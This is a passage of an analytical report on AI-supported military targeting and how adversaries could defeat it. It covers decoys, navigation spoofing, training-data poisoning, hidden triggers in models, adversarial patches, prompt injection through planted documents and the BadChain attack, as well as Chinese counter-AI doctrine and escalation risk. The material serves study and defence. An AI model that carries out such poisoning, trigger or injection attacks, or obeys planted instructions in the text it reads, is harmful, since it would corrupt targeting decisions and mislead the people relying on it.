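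Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI to make it increasingly difficult for forces to hide, but adds that this will make camouflage and decoys more valuable. Lin's review cites several analysts who fear that AI could expose even mobile nuclear missiles by combining data from many sensors.

One of the best ways to tell real launchers from decoys is to watch whether they move. If a real launcher moves on 30 per cent of nights, it has about a 3 per cent chance of staying put for ten nights. In the decoy example, an attacker who watched all 420 flagged objects for ten nights and ruled out those that never moved would wrongly rule out about 5 of the 180 launchers, along with every decoy that nobody had towed. But this takes a great deal of surveillance, and a launcher can fire many times in ten nights. The defender can also tow its decoys. JX Gauss, a Chinese company, already advertises inflatable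 radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

The attacker can also retrain its software, as the 18th Airborne Corps did overnight with pictures of Russian tanks. If retraining cut the share of decoys flagged from 40 to 10 per cent, the attacker's list would hold 180 launchers and 60 decoys, and precision would rise from 43 to 75 per cent. Retraining requires pictures that somebody has correctly labelled as decoys, which the analysts of Iran's launchers lacked. The defender can also respond by disguising real equipment as decoys. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding fake-looking flaws to genuine radio signals, and the same could work for vehicles. Once the model has learned to ignore launchers with visible seams, like those of an inflatable decoy, the defender can paint seams on real launchers.

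The side searching for targets does best against large, fixed objects and when it has weeks to watch. In Iran, US forces faced weak air defences and had heavy AI support, but they still couldn't establish how many small mobile launchers they had destroyed. This favours Geist's position for small mobile targets. It doesn't show that AI made hiding easier, because the same forces might have found even fewer launchers without AI.

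## Can an adversary corrupt the data, the models or the computers?

Decoys and camouflage change what is in front of a sensor. An adversary can also interfere with the signals a sensor receives, the data a model learns from, the model itself, the text a language model reads, or the links and computers that carry all of these. The table lists these points of attack roughly in the order that data reaches them.

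| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on a target list | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and navigation signals | A transmitter or reflector in the right place | Hidden objects, false objects, wrong coordinates | War |
| Training data | A way to get examples into the data set | Errors on a chosen kind of object | Laboratory |
| Hidden trigger in a model | Access to the training data or the model file | Errors only when the trigger is present | Laboratory |
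| Adversarial example | Control over how an object looks or sounds | Missed or mislabelled objects | Small field tests |
| Text for a language model | A document the model will read | False summaries and recommendations | Laboratory |
| Links and data centres | A jammer, malware or a missile | Late targets, or none | War, for links |

*SABER*, a programme page from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, states that attacks on AI models "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to fielded systems remains largely unknown. Both sides would have reasons to keep a successful attack secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

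### False signals

Spoofing sends a receiver false signals that it accepts as real, while jamming blocks the real signals with noise. Neither requires access to the enemy's network. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter much closer than the satellites can overpower them.

Suppose spoofed satellite signals make a drone report its position 300 metres too far east. The detector still labels a launcher correctly, but the software places it, and everything else the drone photographs, about 300 metres too far east. Neither a better detector nor a higher confidence threshold would correct this. An analyst can catch the error by matching roads and buildings in the picture to a map, though a desert has few landmarks. The drone can also check its satellite position against its motion sensors, but the sensors' errors grow with time.

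Russian and Ukrainian forces have jammed and spoofed satellite navigation during their war. There appears to be no public case of this putting false entries on an AI-generated target list.

An adversary can also disturb radar images. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, simulated small metal reflectors that show up as bright spots in synthetic aperture radar. The researchers scored a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it found and identified military vehicles. Reflectors placed on the vehicles cut its score from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. Real reflectors would also draw attention to the spot, and the other side might send a camera to look.

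Transmitters that imitate the radar's own pulses are a greater threat, because they can add false information anywhere in the image and fool people as well as software, but the attacker must track the radar very accurately. *The emerging AI battlespace*, Jingjie He's 2026 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites two reports from November 2023, one about strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea and one about Russia's "invisible defenses" around Sevastopol. Interference that spoils a radar image is a problem for anyone who uses it, with or without AI.

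### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which testers will probably notice. Targeted poisoning affects only one kind of object. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate on a test set of 10,000 images, 20 of which show a certain launcher. If poisoning makes the model fail on all 20, its overall accuracy drops to about 89.8 per cent, a change that few testers would investigate.

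An attacker may need to poison very little of the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, cite experiments in which corrupting 0.005 per cent of it was enough. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It is unknown whether this holds for the much larger models that companies now sell.

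A military detector's training data is harder to poison than a public collection of web pages, because the military can use its own classified images. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison its rivals' military AI. He thinks recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the surest way to do it, but also the hardest and riskiest. He considers US systems vulnerable too, because they rely on public, commercial and foreign data. He gives no example of a military that has poisoned an enemy's AI, and he claims only that poisoning would make misidentification more likely. He acknowledges that it could lead the enemy's system to harm civilians.

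An adversary may sometimes be able to corrupt training data without any access to it, by using decoys that analysts mislabel. Overnight retraining, which the 18th Airborne Corps asked for in Ukraine, works only if people label the new pictures correctly. If analysts label 200 dummy launchers as real ones, they add false examples to their own training data.

The main defence is provenance, a record of where each example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. This works best for images that a military collects itself. Reese and colleagues note that no single organisation can fully vet the public data sets and ready-made models that developers now build on. Software can also search for examples that look unusual, but "clean-label" poisoning uses examples that look normal and have correct labels. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, simple anomaly checks failed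 to stop an attack that corrupted as little as 0.5 per cent of the human ratings used to adjust a language model's behaviour.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its input. In the first published example, an image model classified traffic signs correctly, but a small visual mark on a stop sign could make the model mislabel it. An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning the training data, or by altering the finished model if they can access the file. A launcher detector could pass its acceptance tests and still miss any launcher with the trigger mark on its roof.

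Some triggers work far more reliably than others. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which organisers planted 16 triggers in one image model. Small added pictures, such as a smiley face, caused the intended error 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 43 per cent for everyday objects such as a fork or an apple.

A trigger that works 40 per cent of the time is poor at hiding a launcher. If it works independently in each picture, the launcher has only a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection in all five of five pictures. The same trigger could be quite good at creating false targets. If it makes the detector label a lorry as a launcher in 40 per cent of pictures, there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one false detection in five pictures. A staff can reduce this risk by requiring several matching detections, but it will then miss more launchers that appear only briefly.

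IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find such triggers. Its testers gave research teams clean and trojaned models and had the teams build software to tell the two kinds apart. One method that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that forces a particular wrong answer. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computing power.

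Detectors that did well on strong triggers did not always do well on weak ones. The testers used a score on which 1 means a detector separates clean and trojaned models perfectly and 0.5 means it is guessing. The four best detectors all scored 1 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, scores typically fell by less than 0.05 on weaker triggers. Twelve models are too few to give a precise failure rate, but the results show that a detector's perfect score in one test does not guarantee that a model it passes is clean.

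Clean models can also learn shortcuts that act like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts cause false alarms in the search for trojans, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it without tampering with the model. If nearly every launcher in the training pictures stood beside a generator trailer, moving the trailer away might hide a launcher from the model.

No known method is guaranteed to remove a trojan without damaging the model. When one is found, the military must either accept some remaining risk or withdraw the model, possibly in the middle of a campaign. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible text triggers to search. TrojAI left models with more than about seven billion parameters for later research.

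### RAND's test of adversarial examples

An adversarial example exploits a model's existing weaknesses. The attacker calculates which changes to an input will push the model towards a wrong answer, and these changes may look meaningless to a person. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues imagined a US force using cameras, radar and intercepted voice communications to search for one valuable object. They tested only attempts to hide the object, not decoys or break-ins to the computers.

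The first tests varied what the attacker knew. The model sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and was right 73 per cent of the time before the attack.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including its parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

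Keeping the data and the design secret gave little protection, because an attacker who knew neither could build a substitute model, alter pictures to fool it, and then use the same pictures against the real one. But the pictures were simple and similar to one another, which may have made a good substitute easy to build. The attacker could also change every pixel, which an enemy on the ground can't do in images from a camera in the air.

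The researchers next tested printed patterns, or patches, on a real vehicle. They drove a Jeep around a desert property and filmed it from a drone at heights up to 400 feet, with and without patches. They knew everything about the three detectors they were trying to fool. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches sometimes confused the detectors at low altitude, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

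Zhang and colleagues estimate that hiding a vehicle from a surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and filming from the side would take a patch at least as large as a football field, which is too large for a truck. They also calculate that even a patch that fooled the detector in 99 per cent of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for other software to follow the vehicle. This assumes that each frame is independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the next, and the gaps between failures could be much longer. A satellite that takes one picture a day gives the detector far fewer chances than a video camera.

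The voice test compared subtle attacks with crude ones. The software correctly recognised Mandarin speakers 82 per cent of the time. An adversarial change that people could hardly hear lowered this to 70 per cent, but ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 per cent. The subtle change also failed when the researchers sent it over a radio. They had designed it to fool transcription software, so the comparison somewhat understates what a purpose-built attack could do.

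Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples meant to hide objects threaten US forces less than academic papers imply. The attacker has to know or guess a lot about the model and can't choose the camera's angle or distance. Smoke, nets and static are often cheaper and work better. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had reported only favourable examples.

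### Defences and their costs

One defence in the RAND study was to keep spare models in reserve, so that stealing one would not expose the others. The study split the training data among three models. Under an attack by someone who knew neither the data nor the design, these models were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. Keeping several models can therefore make each one weaker unless a military has plenty of data. Another defence, scrambling the pixels before the model receives them, made the attacks less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20 per cent.

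Combining different sensors is more promising, because a printed patch doesn't affect radar. But several sensors can fail at once. Zhang and colleagues examine the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her tracking history each time. A targeting system should therefore keep an object's tracking history even when its label changes, which would also help analysts notice an attack that makes labels change repeatedly.

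DARPA's *GARD*, a research programme on protecting AI from deception, sought defences against broad classes of attack because most defences work only against particular ones. It also released tools that other researchers can use to test their own defences, including a collection of photographs of physical patches in real surroundings. Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which now oversees MSS. His statement doesn't establish whether MSS uses those tools, or how often they would stop an attacker who knew about them.

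### What has changed since 2022

Recent work on aerial patches mostly addresses the problem that defeated RAND's printed patches. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes physical attacks in aerial and satellite imagery as relatively underexplored, and notes that haze, fog and changing light make them less predictable. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tackles one cause of the gap between digital designs and printed patches. It uses only colours that real inks can produce in designs meant for cameras that look almost straight down. RAND's objection about distance still applies to high-flying aircraft, but it applies less to the small drones that now confirm many targets, since these can fly low enough for a patch to be visible.

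*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) summarizes research by Jingjie He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, on attacks against AI that helps to read satellite images. It lists four threats: poisoning, evasion (which includes adversarial examples), inference (working out what data a model learned from) and extraction (copying the model). Inference and extraction don't corrupt anything themselves, but they give an attacker some of the knowledge that RAND thought an enemy would lack. To extract a model, the attacker usually has to send it many inputs and record the answers, which is much easier with a commercial service than with a classified system.

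The Bulletin article is about arms control and nonproliferation, where inspectors might miss a hidden site. Its proposed defences include controlling access to data and models, monitoring satellite systems better, training people to recognise attacks and planning for failures. The technical studies it cites date from 2024 or earlier, so the article strengthens the case that satellite analysis is vulnerable more than it adds evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

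DARPA's SABER programme may eventually supply that evidence. Its testers will attack AI on ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. According to the programme's published answers to bidders (2025), they will have varying amounts of inside information and must consider several sensors together, such as ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. No results appear to be public, and tests on autonomous vehicles will only partly apply to software that advises a headquarters.

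RAND's conclusion therefore still looks sound for printed patches and distant cameras. It doesn't cover poisoning or language models, where the newer results are more worrying.

### Misleading text

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it analyses as text. If a document contains an instruction, the model may follow it, a weakness known as prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the model, only a way to place text where the system will collect it, such as on a website or in a radio message that the enemy is likely to intercept.

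MSS reportedly processes about six million pages of text a day, so an enemy could probably get one document in. Getting the model to select that document when an officer asks about a certain town would be harder. If the model did select it, its brief might omit a launcher site or treat a rumour as confirmed. False reports can also mislead the model without containing hidden instructions. If 40 reports repeat one planted message about launchers in a village, a model that doesn't detect their common origin may present them as 40 confirmations.

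Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadChain that needs no access to a model's training data or parameters. The attacker adds a false step to worked examples in the prompt, and a trigger in the question then leads the model to a wrong answer. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on average against GPT-4, a model from 2023, and models that reasoned better were more vulnerable. An outsider usually can't write the worked examples in a military system, so this rate doesn't apply to planted reports. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists document retrieval among the stages that attackers can poison.

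No public test appears to show how MSS handles such text. Its developers could limit the damage by preventing the language model from nominating a target on its own and by linking every sentence in a brief to its source. The system's existing data tags may make this linking easier. A second model could search incoming documents for hidden instructions, but it might have the same weaknesses as the first. An officer would still have to ask whether the enemy could have written the source.

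### Jammed links and destroyed data centres

Cutting a link or destroying a data centre usually delays target information or stops it from arriving. Jamming requires a transmitter near the receiver or a very powerful one farther away, malware requires a way into the network, and destroying a data centre requires its location and a weapon that can reach it. Armies have jammed radios for more than a century. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack that Western governments attributed to Russia disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. No public report appears to describe an attack that stopped MSS.

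At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a six-hour outage would affect about 86 targets. Crews who already had their orders could still strike most of the planned targets, but mobile launchers would probably move away. A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one, because the map may still show a launcher's position from hours ago as if it were current. Every item on the display should therefore show when it was last updated.

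Spare data centres, several kinds of radio link and local copies of the data make an outage less likely. If the computers do fail, staff can go back to working by hand, but this is harder if AI has replaced most of them, because a cell of 20 people can't do the work of 2,000.

An intruder on a communication link might alter the data instead of blocking it. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists these links among the possible targets, along with sensors and the places where people store and label data. Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has changed an image since the camera recorded it, but they don't help if the camera recorded a decoy or attached a spoofed position.

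### How one error spreads through thousands of targets

Every analyst who uses a detector gets the same mistakes from it, so an enemy can mislead them all with one hidden trigger. If a detector would normally find 90 of 100 launchers, and each launcher carries a mark that hides it 95 per cent of the time, the detector finds four or five.

Dividing target checks among several models makes it less likely that an enemy will corrupt all of them, but more likely that it will corrupt some. Suppose a force checks 1,000 targets a day with one model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has corrupted it. On average, 100 targets are exposed, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. With ten models that each check 100 targets and carry the same independent risk, the average is still 100. The chance that all ten are corrupt is only one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one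 is corrupt rises to 65 per cent.

Using different models gives protection only if they are really separate. Reese and colleagues note that a trigger in an image model can survive when developers adapt that model to a new task. Ten detectors built from one corrupt original may therefore all contain the same trigger. Different models also give little protection if they all receive the same spoofed coordinates.

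Repetition should make false positives easier to notice, because crews will keep finding tankers where the software reported launchers. Reviewers find missed targets only through spot checks, which are slow. If one in every 1,000 unmarked images contains a hidden launcher, reviewers must check about 3,000 randomly chosen images for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours, and the reviewer must still recognise the launcher.

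According to Zhang and colleagues, a software fix can take only hours to install once developers have it, but noticing the attack may depend on luck and on how often people make spot checks. A headquarters that strikes at the pace of the Iran campaign and takes ten days to notice will have struck about 3,400 targets.

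## How are China, Russia and the United States preparing to use and defeat such systems?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to build their own targeting software and attack their enemy's. They use the term "counter-AI warfare" for operations against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power.

### The Chinese counter-AI triad

Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie set out the idea on 20 May 2025 in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. They assume that enemies such as the United States will depend heavily on AI (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025, *PLA Watch #5*). The first two columns below follow the summary in Defense One.

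| Target | Proposed methods | Possible effect on an American target list |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, poisoned examples, coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle | Decoys on the list, real launchers missing |
| Algorithms | Inputs made to exploit a model's weak spots, or to confuse the "reward" signals it follows | Time lost on fruitless searches |
| Computing power | Missiles or cyberattacks on data centres and links ("hard kill"), electromagnetic noise ("soft kill") | A late list, or none |

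PLA Daily recommends attacking all three at once. If a targeting system has a 70 per cent chance of withstanding each attack, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 34 per cent chance of withstanding all three attacks.

But the attacks can interfere with each other. A dummy launcher misleads an American staff only if the staff receives images of it, so jamming the link that carries them makes the dummy useless. A Chinese commander would have to choose between deceiving a headquarters and cutting it off, or wait to jam the link until the Americans have fired at the dummies.

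The PLA expects similar attacks on its own systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), cites two professors, Kang and Li (apparently the pair mentioned earlier), who worry that an enemy could attack China's computing centres and power plants. A People's Daily article from 1 January 2026, which Chinascope summarised, recommends spare communication links, mobile monitoring stations and radios that keep changing frequency.

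### Training against false targets and bad advice

In August 2023 a PLA Air Force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. The decoy trap at Zhurihe is part of the same effort. Defense One also describes a 2024 Chinese study on how underwater drones could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship.

Other training concerns China's own software. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It called for simulations to include deception, so that officers would practise noticing and overruling bad advice. Later articles proposed war games in which instructors see when an officer overrides an algorithm's wrong advice and hear the officer's reason. Such games should also record how often officers reject correct advice, or they may teach officers to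 distrust the software.

These reports show that some units practise against deception. They don't include scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the pilots or commanders improved.

### The targeting system that China wants

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 Chinese journals with military links. Many concern the steps from finding a target to striking it. Two writers from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan, propose an "order-dispatch" model. Headquarters would publish a live target list without deciding beforehand which unit attacks each target. Software would then compare the available weapons and assign the strikes, much as a taxi app assigns drivers.

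In the Maven Smart System (MSS), the software ranks the weapons and a user picks one. The Chinese writers want their system to assign the weapon and complete the attack "autonomously", which goes beyond decision support. That is hard to reconcile with Lieutenant General He Lei's 2024 call for life-and-death decisions to stay with people. The PLA may not have settled whether people must make these decisions.

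China already has some hardware. Defense One (2025) describes an Intelligent Precision Strike System from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that combines battlefield intelligence from several sources. It is part of a planned network that would connect sensors and weapons across the services. But Wang and colleagues found only discussions of AI speeding up the PLA's decisions, and no concrete case of it. They did find many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. The PLA might be keeping its targeting results secret, or it might not have any yet.

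### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents give a more practical view than journal articles because they describe what a military intends to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024, or about 12 a day. These include requests for robots, virtual reality and smart factories, and the study does not count how many concerned targeting.

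Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, fixing and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software that recognises objects by combining satellite photographs, radar images and video. It also asked for ways to detect camouflaged people and to help missiles distinguish a target from the background. Many requests concerned ships and submarines, which China would need to find in a war over Taiwan. A few were for battle damage assessment, for example by measuring structural damage in panoramic drone images.

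For decision support, one request was for a system that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for software that uses news and social media to predict unrest and political tension.

The PLA has an extra reason to buy such software, because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement. Chinese military writers use the term "five incapables" for officers who can't assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Software could help with each of these. But officers who can't assess a situation alone will also struggle to notice when the software has assessed it wrongly. The new war games are meant to teach them to spot such errors.

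In many requests, the PLA demanded a product within three to six months of the contract, which is one or two of the 90-day cycles in which the 18th Airborne Corps's developers worked. The short deadlines and small budgets suggest that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023.

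A request proves that some part of the PLA wanted a product but, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that a unit adopted it. The collection lacks classified projects, so it may leave out the most advanced work. The requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so its examples are hard for others to check. In some of the space documents, "target" may just mean an object to observe.

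Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek's language models for intelligence work. It also found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The application does not show that a working system was built.

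### Chinese doubts about military AI

Chinese specialists have doubted for years that such systems would work. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the United States. They doubted that it could protect its networks, keep communicating in an intense war, collect and manage enough data, or test its systems properly. They feared that untrustworthy AI could attack friendly troops, kill civilians, or start or widen a war.

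All these articles predate current language models, and their authors may not have known about secret projects. Censors could also have removed harsher criticism. Bresnick therefore treats the articles as evidence of what Chinese experts believed, not of what the PLA could do.

Several of the same complaints appear in later writing. In May 2025 a PLA Daily article described a missile brigade's trouble with incompatible equipment and unconnected databases. Some officers there struggled with too much information or relied too much on automation, according to Morris and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese researchers still lacked real data, especially on underwater sensing and complex air combat. Newer worries include hidden backdoors, false information generated by language models, and "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the options the software presents.

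The shortage of combat data may be the hardest of these to fix. The 18th Airborne Corps could retrain its models with pictures of Russian tanks during a war. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it must rely on data from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Even so, PLA Daily urged the PLA to adopt AI faster after the US campaign against Iran, which it called a "turning point" for AI in war, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

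### Russia's experience in Ukraine

Soviet planners in the 1980s wanted a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which would connect sensors directly to long-range weapons. Russian officers still use the term. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares recent Russian and Chinese writing on how AI will affect military power, but such writing is a poor guide to what Russian units do in Ukraine.

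Dolan describes Russian forces hunting for command posts with a radio search and a drone check. AI could speed up both by sorting signals and labelling vehicles in the drone video. Wang and colleagues note that people still fly most drones in the war by hand and that the drones don't coordinate with one another. People therefore probably still do much of the finding, though there is no good public figure for software's share.

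Russia's experience offers more lessons about surviving an enemy's targeting. Russian forces spread out their units, hid sites with smoke and jammed satellite navigation. The share of American satellite-guided Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell below 10 per cent within months, according to a Ukrainian assessment that The Washington Post reported in 2024.

Jamming can reduce the value of finding targets quickly. Suppose a force finds 300 guns and fires one guided shell at each. If 60 per cent of the shells hit, it hits 180 guns. If jamming cuts the rate to 10 per cent, it hits 30, however accurately the software labelled the guns. The attacker must then change its weapons as well as its AI models. Russia has had more than four years to adapt, whereas the Iran campaign, with its 13,000 targets, gave Iran only 38 days.

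### The United States, NATO and Taiwan

The United States is extending its targeting network to its allies. NATO bought a version of Maven, called MSS NATO, from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, the US Army's commander in Europe, announced a plan called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line. It would connect the allies' ground-based launchers and sensors through shared data, starting in the Baltic states. Donahue led the 18th Airborne Corps when it helped Ukraine find targets.

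In the Pacific, the targets would largely be ships. In 2020 Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested that the ability to sink all of China's vessels in the South China Sea within 72 hours might deter an invasion of Taiwan. This was not an official plan. If there were 300 vessels, US forces would have to sink 100 a day, less than a third of the daily number of targets in Iran. But if each ship took four missiles, they would need 1,200 long-range missiles in three days, and the ships would be moving and shooting back. US forces would probably run short of missiles and tracking capacity before they ran short of identified targets.

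The US military also wants to stop opponents from finding and targeting its forces. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, describes efforts against the sensors that detect US forces, the links that carry targeting data and the command posts that authorise attacks. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, raised the subject with Congress in 2025, and the Navy's 2026 Fighting Instructions also cover it. The American effort resembles the Chinese triad but targets the whole command network rather than just its AI.

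The Atlantic Council's paper is mostly about deterring China before a war, and it finds the US services poorly organised for this. Each has its own doctrine on information operations, and they don't yet have a common understanding of the subject. The military also measures its activity more than its results. For example, it can report how many ships sailed through the Taiwan Strait without knowing whether the voyages made China less likely to attack. Counting targets in Iran also measures activity rather than results.

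US agencies have funded the GARD, TrojAI and SABER research programmes to protect their own AI. Realistic practice also matters. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, the target to find was an inflatable tank, which a real enemy would use to draw fire. Defense One recommends that units playing the enemy get AI-supported reconnaissance and deception equipment, and that every major exercise mix real and fake targets.

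Taiwan has the most immediate reason to prepare against Chinese targeting. An article in the Taiwanese navy's academic journal (2026) recommends interfering with the PLA's AI and using Taiwan's own AI tools to support "mission command", in which local commanders know the aim and can act without waiting for orders. They could then keep fighting after an attack on their headquarters or its network.

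### Why Iran may be a poor guide to a war with China or Russia

In Iran, US forces faced weak air defences, had target lists ready and chose when to start. China or Russia could shoot down many of the drones that confirm a target's identity, jam the links that carry their pictures and fire missiles at the airfields and headquarters that use them. Even Iran hit data centres in the Gulf with drones in 2026.

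Small failure rates at each step of a strike can greatly reduce the number of targets hit. Suppose a strike needs a satellite picture, a second sensor, a link to headquarters, a link to the firing unit and a weapon that gets through. If each works 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, a staff with 1,000 targets would hit about 770. If each works 70 per cent of the time, the same staff using the same software would hit only about 170. The staff could try again after a failure, but a mobile launcher might have left by then, and every repeat attack uses another weapon.

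The 18th Airborne Corps's help to Ukraine does not prove that AI-supported targeting works against Russian forces that jam and hide, because the American cell worked outside Ukraine and Russia did not attack it. In a war between Russia and NATO, the cell and its data centres would be among the first targets.

Some of the results from Iran should carry over to a war with China. China has ports, airfields and radar stations that can't move, and US staffs can study them for years, as they did with many sites in Iran. Software that lets 20 people do the work of many more would also help if missiles destroyed half of a headquarters, provided the survivors had a copy of the data. The rate of dynamic strikes, about 105 a day in Iran, would carry over least well because such strikes depend on live sensors and links. No public exercise appears to have measured that rate with an opponent jamming, deceiving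 and striking the whole network at once.

### Does rapid targeting make escalation more likely?

A country that could lose most of its missiles in one night has a reason to fire them first. PLA Daily (2020) made this argument about AI in general, warning that it leaves an opponent less time to react and so makes a pre-emptive attack more tempting. It also warned that no great power dares to fall behind, and noted that poisoned data can easily mislead the algorithms.

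A government's decision to attack first can depend on both how likely it thinks an enemy attack is and how much harm it expects that attack to do. Suppose it expects to suffer 45 units of harm if it starts a war, 60 if it waits and the enemy attacks, and none if it waits and no attack comes. Attacking first then makes sense only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 75 per cent (45 divided by 60). If rapid targeting raises the harm from being hit first to 90, the threshold drops to 50 per cent.

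Suppose the government's software misclassifies an exercise as preparations for war, or a third country plants false signals, and the estimated chance of attack rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The government would have waited under the old threshold but would attack under the new one. If both sides have fast targeting, each knows the other is making the same calculation. Short warning times make this worse because they leave less time to find the mistake.

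The PLA's interest in software that interprets world events creates another risk. Probasco and colleagues point out that if Chinese leaders relied on it, the United States would have to rethink how it signals in a crisis. A US admiral might keep ships in port to show restraint, but the software might give more weight to thousands of angry social media posts.

Two historical cases support parts of the argument, though neither involved AI. In June 1967 Israel, expecting an Arab attack, struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, which showed how much a surprise attack on exposed forces could gain. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the report. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more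 missiles. An adversary who planted a false alarm could design it to look more convincing.

War games give more direct but weaker evidence. In a RAND game published in 2020, players representing the United States, China and other Asian countries used forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The players faced no real consequences, and the systems could act by themselves, unlike software that advises a staff. A more relevant test would give some teams fast targeting software and others slow tools in the same crisis, and count how often each group attacked first.

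Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two scholars in Beijing, take the opposite view. They argue that AI makes the great powers' conventional forces better at deterring attack without upsetting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. In the calculation above, the risk of nuclear retaliation might increase the harm from attacking first from 45 to 80, which would raise the threshold to 89 per cent even with rapid targeting. Their conclusion holds only as long as neither side fears for its nuclear weapons. An attack on sensors and command posts could raise that fear if the same network also warns of nuclear attack.

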